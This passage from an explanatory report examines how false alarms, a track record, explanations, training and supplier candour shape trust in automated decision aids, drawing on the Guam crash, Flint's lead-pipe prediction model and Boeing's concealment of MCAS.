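False alarms may also damage trust more broadly than misses do. In an experiment published by Stephen Dixon and colleagues in 2007, misses mainly made people less willing to rely on the system when it was silent, while false alarms made them less willing both to rely on its silence and to respond to its alarms.

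The people in charge may respond to nuisance warnings by turning the alarm off. In 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. Guam's air traffic control had conventional software that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The US Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it to stop nuisance warnings, so it gave no warning of this approach. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the restriction as a contributing cause.

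An overhaul shop could reduce the risk by telling inspectors beforehand to expect about one crack in every 23 alarms, and by telling them whenever a follow-up test confirms a crack. Inspectors would then judge the tool by the right standard, but they would still have to deal with the other 22 alarms.

### A city that dropped its model

People can also abandon AI advice that has not failed. Flint, Michigan, had to replace its lead water pipes but had poor records of where they were, so researchers trained a machine learning model to predict which homes had lead pipes. In 2017, crews found pipes that needed replacing at about 70 percent of the homes where they dug, Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2019. In 2018, a new contractor stopped using the model, and the rate fell to about 15 percent. The rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because crews had already visited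 many of the homes at highest risk.

The city had not found a serious error in the model. According to Madrigal, officials were under pressure from residents who did not want crews to skip their homes. The model worked well for engineers deciding where to dig first, but residents wanted to know whether their own pipes were safe, and a low probability did not answer that question. In 2019 a court settlement required the city to use the model's predictions again.

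This is only one case, and the distrust came from residents and politicians more than from engineers. But it shows that a good track record may not be enough if the people affected want a different question answered.

### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Trust also depends on whether the supplier is honest about the system. The best-known recent failure of this kind involved MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and it moved part of the aircraft's tail by itself, so it was not decision support. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings from a single sensor made it do this repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

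Many pilots had not known that MCAS existed. In 2016 the FAA agreed to let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to act at lower speeds and to move the tail about four times as far. In 2021 the company admitted to US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had also failed to tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, far longer than Boeing assumed a pilot would need.

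Pilots had never heard of the software, so they could not calibrate their trust in it. They trusted the aircraft as a whole, and the manufacturer and regulator behind it. After the crashes, trust broke down, even between regulators. EASA grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and did its own review before letting it fly again in Europe in 2021.

The case shows that readable code is not enough. Boeing's engineers could read the rules that MCAS followed, but this did not help pilots who had not been told about them. Candour alone would not have made the aircraft safe either, because MCAS still depended on one sensor. By the time of the second crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and the Ethiopian crew still could not save the aircraft. The case does not show whether machine learning is more dangerous than other software. We also cannot tell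 how much of the trust Boeing lost was due to concealment and how much it would have lost after two crashes anyway.

### Weighing track record, explanation, training and candour

No study has compared these four influences on a single scale, so any ranking has to combine different kinds of evidence. The evidence is strongest for track record. Engine-maintenance users gave performance more than three times the weight of transparency, and test pilots put few false alarms and high reliability first. People may give more weight to what they see for themselves than to a published figure, which would explain why a few visible errors can outweigh good statistics.

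Explanations have a smaller and less predictable effect on trust. They seem to matter most when people cannot easily work out an answer themselves, which is also when they are least able to tell whether the explanation is right.

Training can reduce excessive trust. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more carefully. The sample was small, but the result supports the earlier suggestion to show inspectors some of the cracks the tool missed.

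The supplier's candour is the hardest to measure, but it affects the other three because the supplier usually provides the test results, the explanations and much of the training. People also judge the source directly. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents used a tool that calculated carbon emissions from their travel. Detailed explanations of the calculations did little to change the residents' view of the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a profit-seeking company. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attribute part of the F-16 system's success to close alignment between the engineers and test pilots.

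A company can keep its good reputation after it stops doing what earned it, as Boeing did, so a buyer needs evidence it can check. For example, an overhaul shop could ask the vendor for images of every crack the tool missed in testing, and include blades with similar cracks in its own trial.
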